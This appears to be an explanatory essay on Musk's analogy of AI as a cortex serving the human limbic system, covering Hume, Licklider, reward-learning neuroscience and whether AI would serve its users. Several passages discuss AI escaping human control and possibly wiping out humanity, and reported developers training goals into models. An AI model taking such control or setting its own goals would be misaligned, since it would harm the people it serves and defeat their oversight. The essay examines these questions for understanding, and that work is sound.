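# The limbic-system analogy: humans supplying goals while AI supplies intelligence

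## What Musk claimed, and the older idea behind it

The limbic-system analogy is Elon Musk's idea of what purpose people would serve alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and founded the AI company xAI. Since at least 2016 he has described the human brain as a stack of layers, and over time he came to describe an old, simple layer that produces desires and a newer, more intelligent one that works out how to satisfy them. AI would be another intelligent layer on top, and people would still supply the goals.

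He put this most directly in a podcast conversation with Lex Fridman, released on 2 August 2024. Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, here meaning AI that outthinks people at nearly everything. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's official *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk answered that there is "some argument for humans as a source of will", then added "or purpose". He explained this by comparison with the brain, which has "primitive, limbic elements" that he said even reptiles have, and a cortex that thinks and plans. He said the cortex is much smarter, yet most of its effort goes to satisfying the limbic part. His main example was sex, which people put a huge amount of thought into getting, usually for pleasure and with no wish for children.

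"Limbic system" is an old label for a group of brain regions involved in emotion and motivation, and neuroscientists dispute whether those regions form a real system. Musk uses the term for whatever in the brain supplies basic drives. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, central to perception, planning and language, and in the analogy it is the part that reasons. He calls what comes on top of both the tertiary layer, which is now phones, laptops and other computing devices and will later be AI. In this report, the goal-setter is the part of a system whose aims the other parts should serve. On Musk's account, that is the limbic system in the brain and the human in the analogy.

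Musk went from the brain to AI in one heavily hedged sentence. He said that if the limbic system provides the will to do something, and this will passes through the cortex to the computers, then perhaps all the AI would be doing is "trying to make the human limbic system happy". He prefaced this with "I don't know" and limited it to "a benign scenario", but gave no argument that this scenario was the likely one. He also thought that something similar was already happening, since dating apps such as Tinder use a great deal of electricity and computing to serve the limbic drive to find a partner.

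### From a third layer to a source of will

Musk described the mind in layers before he described humans as supplying the will. At Recode's Code Conference in 2016, he was looking for a way to keep people from becoming something like pets of a superintelligence. Digital Trends reported that the best answer he could offer was to add a digital layer above the cortex, which would work "symbiotically" with a person just as the cortex does with the limbic system. In that remark, both layers benefit and neither serves the other.

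In February 2017 Musk told an audience in Dubai that a fast connection between brain and computer could bring about such a symbiosis. Fortune (2017) quotes him as saying that it "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". He treated these as two separate problems, which matters for interpreting his later statements.

Musk made the analogy exact that same year in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a long article based partly on interviews with him. He said that if people and AI were joined tightly enough, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'". It would be you, and it would relate to your cortex as your cortex relates to your limbic system. In such a merged mind, a person and an AI are joined so closely, for instance by a brain implant, that they act as one agent. The article explains this with everyday speech. A hungry person says "I'm hungry" and would never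 say that the limbic system is hungry, and someone whose AI layer had just solved a problem would likewise say "I got it". Musk wanted the merger for safety. He thought that separate AIs, vastly more intelligent than people, might pursue ends contrary to human interests, and that the more separate they were, the more likely they would be to turn on us.

The word "will" also appears in the same article, but in a different argument. Musk was worried that a small group might monopolise AI. He reasoned that if AI were linked to the will of a large number of people, the outcome would be one that a large number of people wanted. He repeated the idea in 2018, when, according to Organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk*, he predicted that if billions of people took up the technology, the future would be "the sum of human will". Both remarks assume that human will steers AI and concern only how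 widely that power is spread.

Also in 2018, Musk began to rank the layers, saying that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system" and that people who believe the thinking part of them is in charge are mostly wrong. The fan site muskwiki traces the line to episode 1169 of Joe Rogan's podcast. He went further in the 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*, where he called the human brain a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it. He said you would expect the smart thing to control the dumb thing, but "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". He added that the limbic system doesn't understand what the cortex is doing and passes on its impulses when it is hungry, tired or angry.

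Nearly all the elements of the later claim were in place by 2019, but Musk drew a more modest conclusion from them. He said the cortex and limbic system work together well despite the gap in intelligence, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. He suggested that a digital layer far smarter than the cortex might therefore "coexist peacefully" with both. He saw this as room for optimism, but put the chance that Neuralink would make a merger possible only at "above zero percent", joking that it had perhaps started at one in a million and was improving.

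In 2019 the conversation was about danger, and the brain served as an example of a less intelligent part and a more intelligent part coexisting without disaster. In 2024 Fridman asked what humans would be good for, and Musk used the same example to give them a role as a source of will. Humans would then do more than survive alongside AI, because they would contribute something it would otherwise lack.

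### Hume and Licklider

The idea that intelligence has no aims of its own is much older than brain scans. David Hume gave it its classic form in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued, roughly, that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds out what causes what, and that neither by itself moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without some such want he wouldn't care about the total. On this view, every action needs a passion to motivate it, and reason can only guide the action.

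Musk's version resembles Hume's account with brain regions added, but Hume's passions include calm ones such as benevolence and kindness to children, while Musk's examples are mostly sex and food. Hume also doesn't say that one part is stupider than another. He does support Musk in holding that even a brilliant reasoner needs a passion. But the passion doesn't have to be someone else's, so an AI with its own aims would also be consistent with his argument.

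Hume also conceded that reason can end a desire by correcting the belief behind it, and that a false belief can start one. Musk leaves this out. In Hume's example, a man may long for a certain fruit because he believes it is delicious, but he stops wanting it once he is convinced that he is mistaken. Because the passions depend on reason for all their information, reason is in a stronger position than the word "slave" suggests.

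The other precursor is J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and early computer scientist. When Musk spoke in Dubai, an article carried by The Verge Today noted that Licklider had written about human-computer symbiosis 57 years before. "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, think up the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. Licklider had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of what he called thinking time went into preparation, such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs, which he wanted machines to do.

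Licklider's human sets the goals and the computer serves them, but the human is also the better thinker of the two, and checks the results and changes course when they disappoint. In Musk's version, the machine does nearly all of the thinking and the person supplies only the desires. Licklider thought it quite possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he described the partnership as an interim that might last ten years or five hundred.

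Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described another division of labour to Fridman in 2020, this one without a merger. He imagined people as the board of a company and an AI as its chief executive. Citizens would vote on what the AI that represents them should do, and the AI would do it. Humans supply the goals here too, but unlike a limbic system as Musk describes it, a board knows that it is a board, hears reports and can dismiss the chief executive.

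### The argument in four premises

Musk never laid his suggestion out as an argument. Put together from what he said between 2017 and 2024, it comes to this:

1. In the brain, a less intelligent part sets the goals for a smarter one.
2. An AI would stand to a person as the cortex stands to that less intelligent part.
3. So the AI would serve human goals.
4. Supplying goals is a real role for humans, and a lasting one.

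Premise 1 is a claim about neuroscience, but Musk's evidence for it is everyday observation, chiefly the amount of effort people put into sex. That effort shows that the cortex does a lot to satisfy people's drives, but not that the drives set all of their goals. Fridman immediately objected that people also want things like an end to suffering.

The argument depends most on premise 2, which Musk has stated in more than one way. In 2017 he described the AI as relating to the *cortex* as the cortex relates to the limbic system. In 2024 he described the AI as trying to please the limbic system, with the cortex somewhere in between. The premise as formulated above puts the whole person in the limbic system's place. These versions would lead to quite different AIs, since one would serve appetites and another would serve whatever a person had decided on after thinking it over.

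Musk also applies the analogy to both a merged mind and ordinary devices. His 2017 argument depended on a merger close enough to keep the AI from becoming an outsider. In 2024 he already counted a phone with Tinder on it as the tertiary layer. But the company that runs Tinder's servers has aims besides its users' happiness, whereas a user's cortex serves nobody else. Even if premise 2 holds for a merged mind, it may fail for an AI that somebody else owns and operates, which is the kind people use today.

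Premise 3 follows only if whatever keeps the cortex serving the limbic system would also be present in an AI. In 2019 Musk used the brain as evidence, arguing that because its two layers work together, there is some reason to hope that a third would work with them. This is weak evidence because it rests on a single example, in which the two layers developed together in one skull, while engineers build AI separately. In 2024, with the phrase "in a benign scenario", Musk instead assumed that the AI is well disposed and used the brain to describe what its good behaviour might consist of. This is much easier to defend, but it gives no reason to expect the good behaviour.

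Only premise 4 answers Fridman's question, and Musk said the least about it. Calling humans a "source" of will could mean that AI needs them continuously, as a river needs its spring. It could also mean that AI needed them only once, as a company needs someone to write its founding charter but can carry on for a century after that person's death.

### Having a use and being in control

In Dubai, Musk listed the usefulness problem and the control problem separately, but the limbic-system analogy tends to blur the distinction. Humans are useful if something would be missing without them, whereas being in control means they can decide what the AI does and can stop or redirect it.

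A creature can supply goals to a more intelligent one and still be in charge of very little, as Musk's own comparison with a house cat shows. He told Wait But Why that people who failed to merge with AI would be left useless, or like a pet, "like a house cat or something", then added that a house cat would be a good outcome. A cat is a source of will in its household, since someone gets up early to feed it when it is hungry. But that person also decides whether it will have kittens, which rooms it may enter and when it goes to the vet.

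Musk's account of the brain goes well beyond this. He said in 2018 that the limbic system is "in charge", and in 2019 that it "controls the smart thing". Applied to AI, those words support the strong reading of the analogy, in which people would direct the superintelligence. His 2024 wording is weaker. The cortex is "in service to" the limbic system and humans are a "source of will", which fits an AI that works to satisfy people but decides for itself how to do that and what counts as satisfaction. Even the 2019 conversation contains a reason to prefer this weak reading. If the limbic system has no idea what the cortex is doing, then a person in the same position could feel pleased or displeased with the AI's results but could not supervise its work.

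### What Musk has said since

On 21 August 2025, according to TelecomLive's *Elon Musk's bizarre prediction for future*, Musk posted that AI "is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system", using gaming slang for beating something with a single blow. The rest of the post, reported by Futurism, predicts that AI will nevertheless *raise* the birth rate and ends, "Also, we're gonna program it that way." He did not explain the post, and it is too flippant to support much interpretation. Still, the influence runs in the opposite direction from 2024, with AI, the top layer, now overwhelming the limbic system at the bottom. Musk had raised a related worry before in Axios' *Elon Musk*, an interview about merging with machines, where he warned of propaganda that an AI improves within milliseconds by watching how people react.

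The "we" in the post refers to whoever programs the AI, and the goal they give it, more births, is their own. The AI would pursue that goal by acting on other people's limbic systems. Some humans would then be a source of will for the AI, while others would have their wants shaped for them. The 2024 answer was about humans in general and doesn't account for that difference.

In February 2026 Musk talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in a conversation carried by both the Dwarkesh Podcast and Collison's show, Cheeky Pint. Patel asked whether a small human population should control a vast amount of AI, trade with it without controlling it, or have some other relation to it. Musk said he found it difficult to imagine that humans would be in charge if they had one per cent of the combined intelligence. If there were a million times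 more silicon intelligence than biological, he said, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He said people could instead try to give the AI the right values.

He repeated the forecast in July 2026, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, published as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He guessed that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. When she asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, he replied that the gap between AI and people would be greater than the gap between people and chimpanzees, and that it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge.

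These statements contradict the strong reading and undercut the reasoning behind it. As Musk presented it in 2019, the limbic system was interesting because it broke the rule that smarter things control dumber ones. The chimpanzee comparison relies on that rule. Musk could answer that a chimpanzee and a human are separate creatures, whereas a limbic system and a cortex are parts of one. That would fit what he said in 2017, when he treated separateness as the whole danger. But the hopeful half of the analogy would then apply only to merged minds, and his 2026 forecasts concern AI in general.

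The weak reading involves no contradiction, and the July interview lends it some support. Musk told Minton Beddoes that the most likely outcome is an age of abundance in which anyone can have anything they can think of. Human wants would then still determine a good part of what AI produces, though humans would be well looked after rather than in charge. This is close to an AI that tries to make the human limbic system happy.

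In the conversation with Patel, Musk gave a different reason for keeping people around, which is harder to fit with the analogy. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe, which is xAI's stated mission, would find humanity more interesting than a lot of rocks and would want to see how it develops. Wiping people out would gain the AI only a few more robots or solar cells and would lose the information that humanity contains. Patel doubted that humans were the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms, and Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities. In this argument, the AI's makers give it a purpose in advance, and from then on people matter as something worth watching. Humans are a source of will when they set that purpose, which gives them a real role under premise 4 but not obviously a lasting one.

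## How motivation and reasoning work together in the brain

Musk's first premise was that a less intelligent part of the brain sets the goals for a smarter one. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned the layered picture of the brain that he draws on. A newer account keeps something close to his premise, but it locates goal-setting in a different part of the brain and gives that part less control.

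### MacLean's three brains

The layered picture comes from the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who coined the term "limbic system" in 1952 (*Psychoanalysis and Affective Neuroscience*). He later argued that people have a "triune brain" made up of three brains from different stages of evolution. In his account, the oldest was a reptilian brain, consisting of the brainstem and the basal ganglia (clusters of cells deep in the forebrain), which handled movement and basic bodily functions. Early mammals added the limbic system, which brought emotion, and later mammals added the neocortex, the large outer part of the cortex, which brought reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes his description of the three as "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time.

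Musk's remark that even reptiles have "limbic elements" is closer to the truth than MacLean's view, since MacLean thought reptiles had little more than the bottom brain. Reptiles do have counterparts of the limbic structures, which is one reason MacLean's theory failed.

Specialists who compare animal brains reject the theory because vertebrates did not acquire their brain parts in that order. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen explained this to psychologists in a 2020 article, "Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside", which Salon's *No, you don’t have a “lizard brain”* (2020) brought to general readers. According to *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026), all vertebrates have essentially the same segments from the forebrain to the spinal cord, and evolution added none on the way to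 humans. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that even the earliest jawed fish had basal ganglia, so these can't have begun with reptiles. Species differ mostly in the proportions of their brain parts. Steffen and colleagues compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout with changed proportions rather than a new organ added to one. The supposedly ancient parts have also kept changing, and *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* describes clusters of cells in the human brainstem that have no known counterpart in other species.

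None of this refutes premise 1 by itself, since one part of the brain could set goals for another regardless of which evolved first. But without MacLean's account of how the brain evolved, there is much less reason to treat the limbic system and the cortex as two separate minds, one inherited from reptiles and one our own. Steffen and colleagues also object that the cortex, brainstem and limbic structures are all active together during an emotional response, and that no fear circuit lies dormant until something frightening happens. This objection matters more here because it concerns how the parts work today.

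### Is the limbic system a unit?

Imam and colleagues use the term "limbic system" but concede that researchers don't agree on what the system does or which parts belong to it. Most lists include the amygdala, which helps animals learn about threats, and the hippocampus, which is essential for memory and navigation. Steffen and colleagues argue that the hippocampus alone shows that the limbic system is not purely an emotional centre, and report that neuroscientists now seldom use the term to explain how the brain works. Even the amygdala may be less important to human emotion than its reputation suggests. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, notes that damage to it impairs some conditioned responses but barely changes most human emotional behaviour and feeling.

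There is also evidence that the limbic parts do belong together. Imam and colleagues compared brain measurements from 182 mammal species and found that the sizes of these parts vary together. After adjusting for the size of the rest of the brain, they found that species with larger smell-related areas tended to have a larger hippocampus (correlation 0.46) and a smaller neocortex (−0.63). In the nine-banded armadillo, the hippocampus is twice the expected size and the neocortex is 2.8 times smaller than expected.

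Imam and colleagues, however, propose that the limbic system and the neocortex differ in how they organise information. Their explanation doesn't involve drives or treat either region as the source of desire. They took artificial neural networks trained on different kinds of data and laid out what each had learned on a flat, cortex-like sheet. Images, touch and speech produced orderly maps, in which neighbouring units deal with neighbouring parts of the input, while smells and memories of how things are related produced scattered ones. The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, fits what Musk is talking about much better than the hippocampus does, but it isn't among the limbic parts they list.

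### A small innate part and a large learning part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, probably has the strongest modern version of Musk's premise. He agrees that the triune brain model is wrong, and says Musk is one of several people who divide the brain into two parts as he does but keep the outdated evolutionary history.

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part has to learn its job, not by its evolutionary age. His *learning subsystem* produces nothing useful at birth and acquires its abilities from experience. It makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. Some of its circuits do specific jobs directly, such as raising goosebumps in the cold, and others supply the signals from which the learning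 subsystem learns. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work explains that squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things, even though their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

The two parts interact in a loop that starts with innate sensing. When a toddler first eats a strawberry, signals from the tongue reach a taste centre in the brainstem that responds to sweetness without any training, while the hypothalamus registers whether the body is short of energy. The steering subsystem needs its own detectors because the genome can't specify which neurons in the child's cortex will later learn to respond to strawberries. Similarly, in vision, a mostly innate structure called the superior colliculus detects motion, faces and threats separately from the visual cortex.

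If a strawberry tastes sweet and the body needs food, the steering subsystem sends a reward signal, a measure of how good an outcome was that shapes what a learning system does next. Circuits in the learning subsystem then learn to predict that signal from whatever came before it. Soon the sight of a strawberry sets off a prediction of reward, and later the thought of one does too. Byrnes calls these circuits Thought Assessors and suggests that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them, many of which predict innate reactions other than reward, such as crying or running away.

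Once the child's cortex has a model of the kitchen, it can plan possible actions, such as opening the fridge or pulling at a parent's sleeve. Its predictions about each plan make some more attractive than others. The child acts on the most attractive one and either gets a strawberry or doesn't. The outcome corrects the predictions, and the loop repeats.

In several respects this is what Musk described. A small part of the brain, with very little ability to learn, directs a much larger and more capable part. The small part also lacks the larger part's concepts, so the hypothalamus has no representation of a dating app or a mortgage. But "limbic system" is the wrong label for the small part, because the amygdala and the hippocampus, the best-known limbic structures, both belong to the part that learns. If the brain has a goal-setter like the one Musk describes, most of the limbic system is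 among the parts it trains.

Asterisk's essay cites some evidence for the division. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had encoded many specific instructions in those areas and left the cortex as a more uniform learning device. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company. But the essay, though sympathetic to Byrnes, calls his theory "far from validated in its details", and the Thought Assessors in particular remain a hypothesis.

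### The reward prediction error

Neuroscience and machine learning share a formula for how a learner comes to predict reward. It gives the reward prediction error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the animal's previous situation and s′ is its new one. V(s) and V(s′) are the animal's learned estimates of how much reward will follow from each, and r is the reward it has just received. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. So δ measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the animal expected. After each step the animal corrects V(s) by a fraction of δ, raising it if δ is positive and lowering it if δ is negative.

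Suppose a monkey sees a light and then, one step later, receives juice worth 10 units, with γ = 0.9. The first time, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. After many repetitions, it expects the full 10 when the juice is due, and the light, which comes one step earlier, has acquired a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The juice now produces no error, since 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The light still comes as a surprise and produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

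Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found in the 1990s that many dopamine neurons in monkeys fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkeys learn that a light predicts the juice, the neurons fire at the light instead, and they stop firing when the expected juice doesn't come.

The formula also helps show how much control the innate part has. In Byrnes's terms, the steering subsystem supplies r, while V is learned. When the light comes on for the trained monkey, r is zero but the error signal is still large, so the signal at that moment depends entirely on what the animal has learned. Much of adult life is similar. Someone who gets a job offer is delighted long before the job pays for any food. But if r stayed at zero permanently, the learned estimates would gradually fall to zero too, because they ultimately depend on rewards actually received.

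### How a bodily need can change a goal at once

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, showed that a cue that had always come before something unpleasant can become attractive to an animal before the animal has had a better experience with it. Learned values therefore don't fully explain what an animal finds attractive.

Researchers trained rats with metal levers that slid into the cage. Each time one lever appeared, the researchers infused a salt solution, about three times as concentrated as seawater, into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A second lever came before sugar water and a third before nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected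 the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again without any salt.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day, while their behaviour towards the other levers hardly changed. None of them had tasted the salt solution since the injections, so they had never found it pleasant. Once their sodium levels returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction.

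Robinson and Berridge explain this with a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In this model, the brain recalculates a cue's attraction each time the cue appears, by combining its learned value with a factor κ (kappa) that represents the body's current state. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the brain adds the logarithm of κ to the learned value. Normally κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. For example, if the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and a lack of sodium raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the lever's value becomes about +1. The rat then approaches the lever it used to avoid.

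This is strong evidence of upward influence from the body's needs. A change in the rats' chemistry changed what they pursued, even though they had learned nothing new about the world. In other rats, the salt cue and the lack of sodium together produced a large rise in activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the basal ganglia involved in motivation, and a smaller rise in part of the prefrontal cortex.

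The reward also depends on bodily need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats' dopamine neurons are normally less active than at rest when the animals taste salt, but after sodium depletion respond to it even more strongly than they had to sugar. A later model, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, builds this into a learning program that tracks how far the body is from balance. The model would explain why salt tastes good to a depleted rat, but it is less clear that it would explain why the rats approached the lever before they had tasted anything.

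A lack of sodium could send the rats to the metal lever only if they had already learned that the lever meant salt. Robinson and Berridge also mention earlier experiments in which sodium-deprived rats did not repeat an action that had once earned them salt until they had tasted salt again. Salt may be a special case, since the researchers who recorded dopamine know of no other food that switches between punishment and reward in this way. The experiment is mainly about wanting, which is separable from liking, although most of these rats showed signs of both.

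### Damasio's patients and the gambling task

The best-known evidence that human reasoning depends on emotion comes from Antonio Damasio and his colleagues. They studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Such patients may do well on intelligence tests and still make ruinous decisions about money, work and friends. Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which proposes that when people consider an option that resembles something in their past, a bodily reaction such as a racing heart or sweating palms marks it as good or bad and helps them choose well. He thought the patients had lost these markers.

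Damasio's group tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay $100 a card, but their losses leave the player $250 down after every ten cards. Decks C and D pay only $50 a card but leave the player $250 up. Losses are frequent in A and C, while B and D have one larger loss in every ten cards, which in deck B is $1,250. According to Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, healthy players began with the bad decks and gradually moved to the good ones, while the patients stayed with the bad decks. The healthy players' skin conductance, a measure of sweating, also changed as they chose, while the patients' stayed low. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues concluded that unconscious biases guide people's choices before they know which decks are better.

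Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the players knew so little. They thought Bechara's open-ended questions had missed much of what people knew, so they asked more precise ones, including what result to expect from each deck on average. Players asked these questions knew early in the game which decks were better, and their choices matched that knowledge. Healthy people might therefore do well simply because they had worked out which decks were better.

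In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that the new experiment had included no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They also maintained that emotion affects both conscious and unconscious decisions. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* similarly argues that critics of the hypothesis tend to assume the markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

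Later work casts doubt on the original claim about timing. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded skin conductance and asked players what they knew after every ten cards. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and before then their anticipatory skin responses did not distinguish good decks from bad. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found that healthy players weren't very far-sighted, taking only 59 to 64 of their 100 cards from the good decks, depending on the questionnaire. They also chose deck B far more often than deck A, though the two lose the same amount of money, apparently because deck B usually pays out.

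Maia and McClelland did not test the patients, who did choose badly in the original experiments, whatever the reason. Their difficulties support the view that making good decisions requires valuing the options as well as knowing about them. But they give Musk's view little support, because the damaged area is part of the cortex. Rolls argues that the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with that area, computes how rewarding things are, and that the anterior cingulate cortex, further back along the midline, helps animals and people learn which actions will obtain them. If he is right, the cortex does much of the valuing that Musk assigns to the layer below it.

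### Influence from the cortex downwards

People can also change an emotional response by thinking differently about its cause, which psychologists call reappraisal. In a typical experiment, volunteers in a brain scanner look at upsetting photographs. They respond naturally to some and reinterpret others, for example by deciding that women crying outside a church have come from a wedding. Kevin Ochsner and colleagues (2002), in "Rethinking Feelings", found that reinterpretation reduced the volunteers' negative feelings, increased activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and decreased it in the amygdala. Jason Buhle and colleagues (2014) combined 48 studies of reappraisal and found much the same pattern, with greater activity in regions that support deliberate control and a change in the amygdala.

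Scans like these show that two changes occur together, but they can't prove on their own that the prefrontal cortex caused the change in the amygdala. And if Byrnes's division is right, the amygdala belongs to the learning subsystem, so reappraisal may show only that one learned part of the brain affects another, not that the cortex can influence the hypothalamus or brainstem.

Steffen and colleagues describe a proposal by the neuroscientists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Kyle Simmons, in which cortical areas predict what the body will soon need. The cortex sends these predictions through the amygdala, hypothalamus and other structures to the spinal cord, adjusting the heart, hormones and immune system in advance. This would explain why a person's heart can pound on the way to a difficult meeting even when nothing in the corridor is innately alarming.

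In songbirds, what counts as a reward depends partly on what the bird has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk's essay, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The urge to imitate is presumably innate, but the standard for success can't be, because it depends on which song the bird heard.

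### Where human goals come from

Human goals seem to have a similarly mixed origin. Rolls estimates that there may be around 100 primary reinforcers, things such as sweet tastes, pain and pleasant touch that are rewarding or punishing without any learning, and that different genes specify each of them. Getting out of debt is not among them, and Byrnes treats that kind of goal as the joint product of innate drives and learned content. Having the concept of debt at all requires a cortex, or something like one. Fridman's objection to Musk, that people also want an end to suffering, involves the same kind of goal. Distress at a crying child may be largely innate, but wanting to end the suffering of strangers and animals one will never meet requires a very general concept, which the hypothalamus does not contain.

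Such goals can also conflict with the drives. A person on a religious fast feels hungry but doesn't eat. Rolls allows for this when he argues that the brain's reasoning systems can supply goals different from those of its emotional systems. Byrnes could answer that the fast appeals to the person because of other innate rewards, perhaps the approval of people they admire. He may be right about the motive's origin, but the innate reward for approval doesn't specify fasting. In another family, it might have led the person to pursue a different goal.

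So premise 1 is partly right. A simple, mostly innate system can train a much more intelligent one without understanding what that system is doing, and this probably happens in every human brain. But Musk is wrong to treat this training as setting goals. The cortex also influences the body's needs and the reward signal, and it constructs many of the aims people would name if asked what they wanted from life. If an AI did relate to people as the cortex relates to the hypothalamus and brainstem, people would supply the rewards it learned from, but it would have some goals that no person had chosen.

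## Whether an AI would serve a person as the cortex serves older brain regions

Premise 2 of Musk's argument puts an AI in the cortex's place and a person in the place of the regions below it. That supports a conclusion about AI only if whatever keeps the cortex working for those regions would also keep an AI working for a person. Musk has never said what that is, but five features of the brain plausibly do the job:

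1. The cortex and the older regions share one body and one fate.
2. The older regions' signals train the cortex from before birth.
3. The cortex has no rival source of reward.
4. The older regions have senses of their own.
5. The cortex has little power to rewrite the older regions.

"Older regions" is a loose name for the hypothalamus and brainstem, the main parts of the steering subsystem in Byrnes's account. The list is untested, since nobody can give a cortex a separate body, but it is specific enough to compare an AI against.

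### One body and a shared fate

If a person's brainstem stops working, the cortex soon dies too. This shared body matters mainly because of its effect on evolution. Animals whose brains neglected food, water or mates left few descendants, so natural selection favoured brains in which the learning part responds to the body's needs. A newborn, for example, feeds without knowing that it would otherwise starve.

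A commercial AI model runs in data centres, where its developer can copy it onto thousands of machines, and it keeps running when one of its users dies. Companies do select among models, keeping those that customers like and retiring the others, but this favours whatever customers will pay for, which may differ from what is good for them. AI as a whole still depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. But it depends on human labour in general and hardly at all on the welfare of a particular person, and this dependence would weaken if robots took over the work.

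A merged mind might come closer to the cortex's role. If an AI ran entirely on an implant that was powered by the body and impossible to copy, it would die with its owner. But a more likely design is a small device in the skull that exchanges signals with a large model elsewhere, much as a phone does now. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes empirical research on such integration as infeasible for now, partly because the implants are at such an early stage, so any claim about how a merged mind would behave is a guess.

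Even in people, sharing a body doesn't guarantee that the cortex will serve older brain regions. Hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause, despite the hunger that the hypothalamus produces.

### Whose signals train the AI

The older regions start training the cortex very early. Mark Blumberg's laboratory at the University of Iowa found that the brainstem makes newborn rats' limbs twitch during sleep, and that sensations from these twitches activate the developing cortex. Newborn rats are about as developed as a human fetus. After a human is born, reward signals for food, warmth and company also train the cortex, which learns its job entirely within the brain it serves.

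A language model does more or less that. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, without using anyone's hunger, pleasure or approval as a training signal. Its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, using ratings from paid workers or other AI models, and to complete tasks such as coding, using automatic tests. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* suggests that the model after the first stage roughly resembles Byrnes's learning subsystem, but notes that it can imitate all kinds of characters, well-meaning or not, and that providers work hard to train one personality into it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's flagship model of September 2026, has a section called "Alignment Values Training".

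Users come to the model after it has been trained. They can give it instructions, and the product may store notes about them, but neither normally changes what training built into the model. If a user clicks a thumbs-up, the developer may use it in later training, along with the clicks of millions of others.

In today's AI, then, the developer plays the role that the hypothalamus and brainstem play in the brain. For example, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that he would make a point of telling Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. Musk, rather than the person using Grok to plan a holiday, chose that goal.

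Developers mostly train their models to follow users' instructions. The user's wishes count for a great deal, but only because the developer has decided they should, and the developer can limit them or change its mind. By contrast, the hypothalamus makes a person hungry without a third party having to allow it.

Someone could in principle train an AI from scratch on one person's signals, perhaps through an implant. The AI would have to learn language, physics and everything else from that person's reactions, or learn them elsewhere first, as models do now.

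### Rival rewards and preferences of its own

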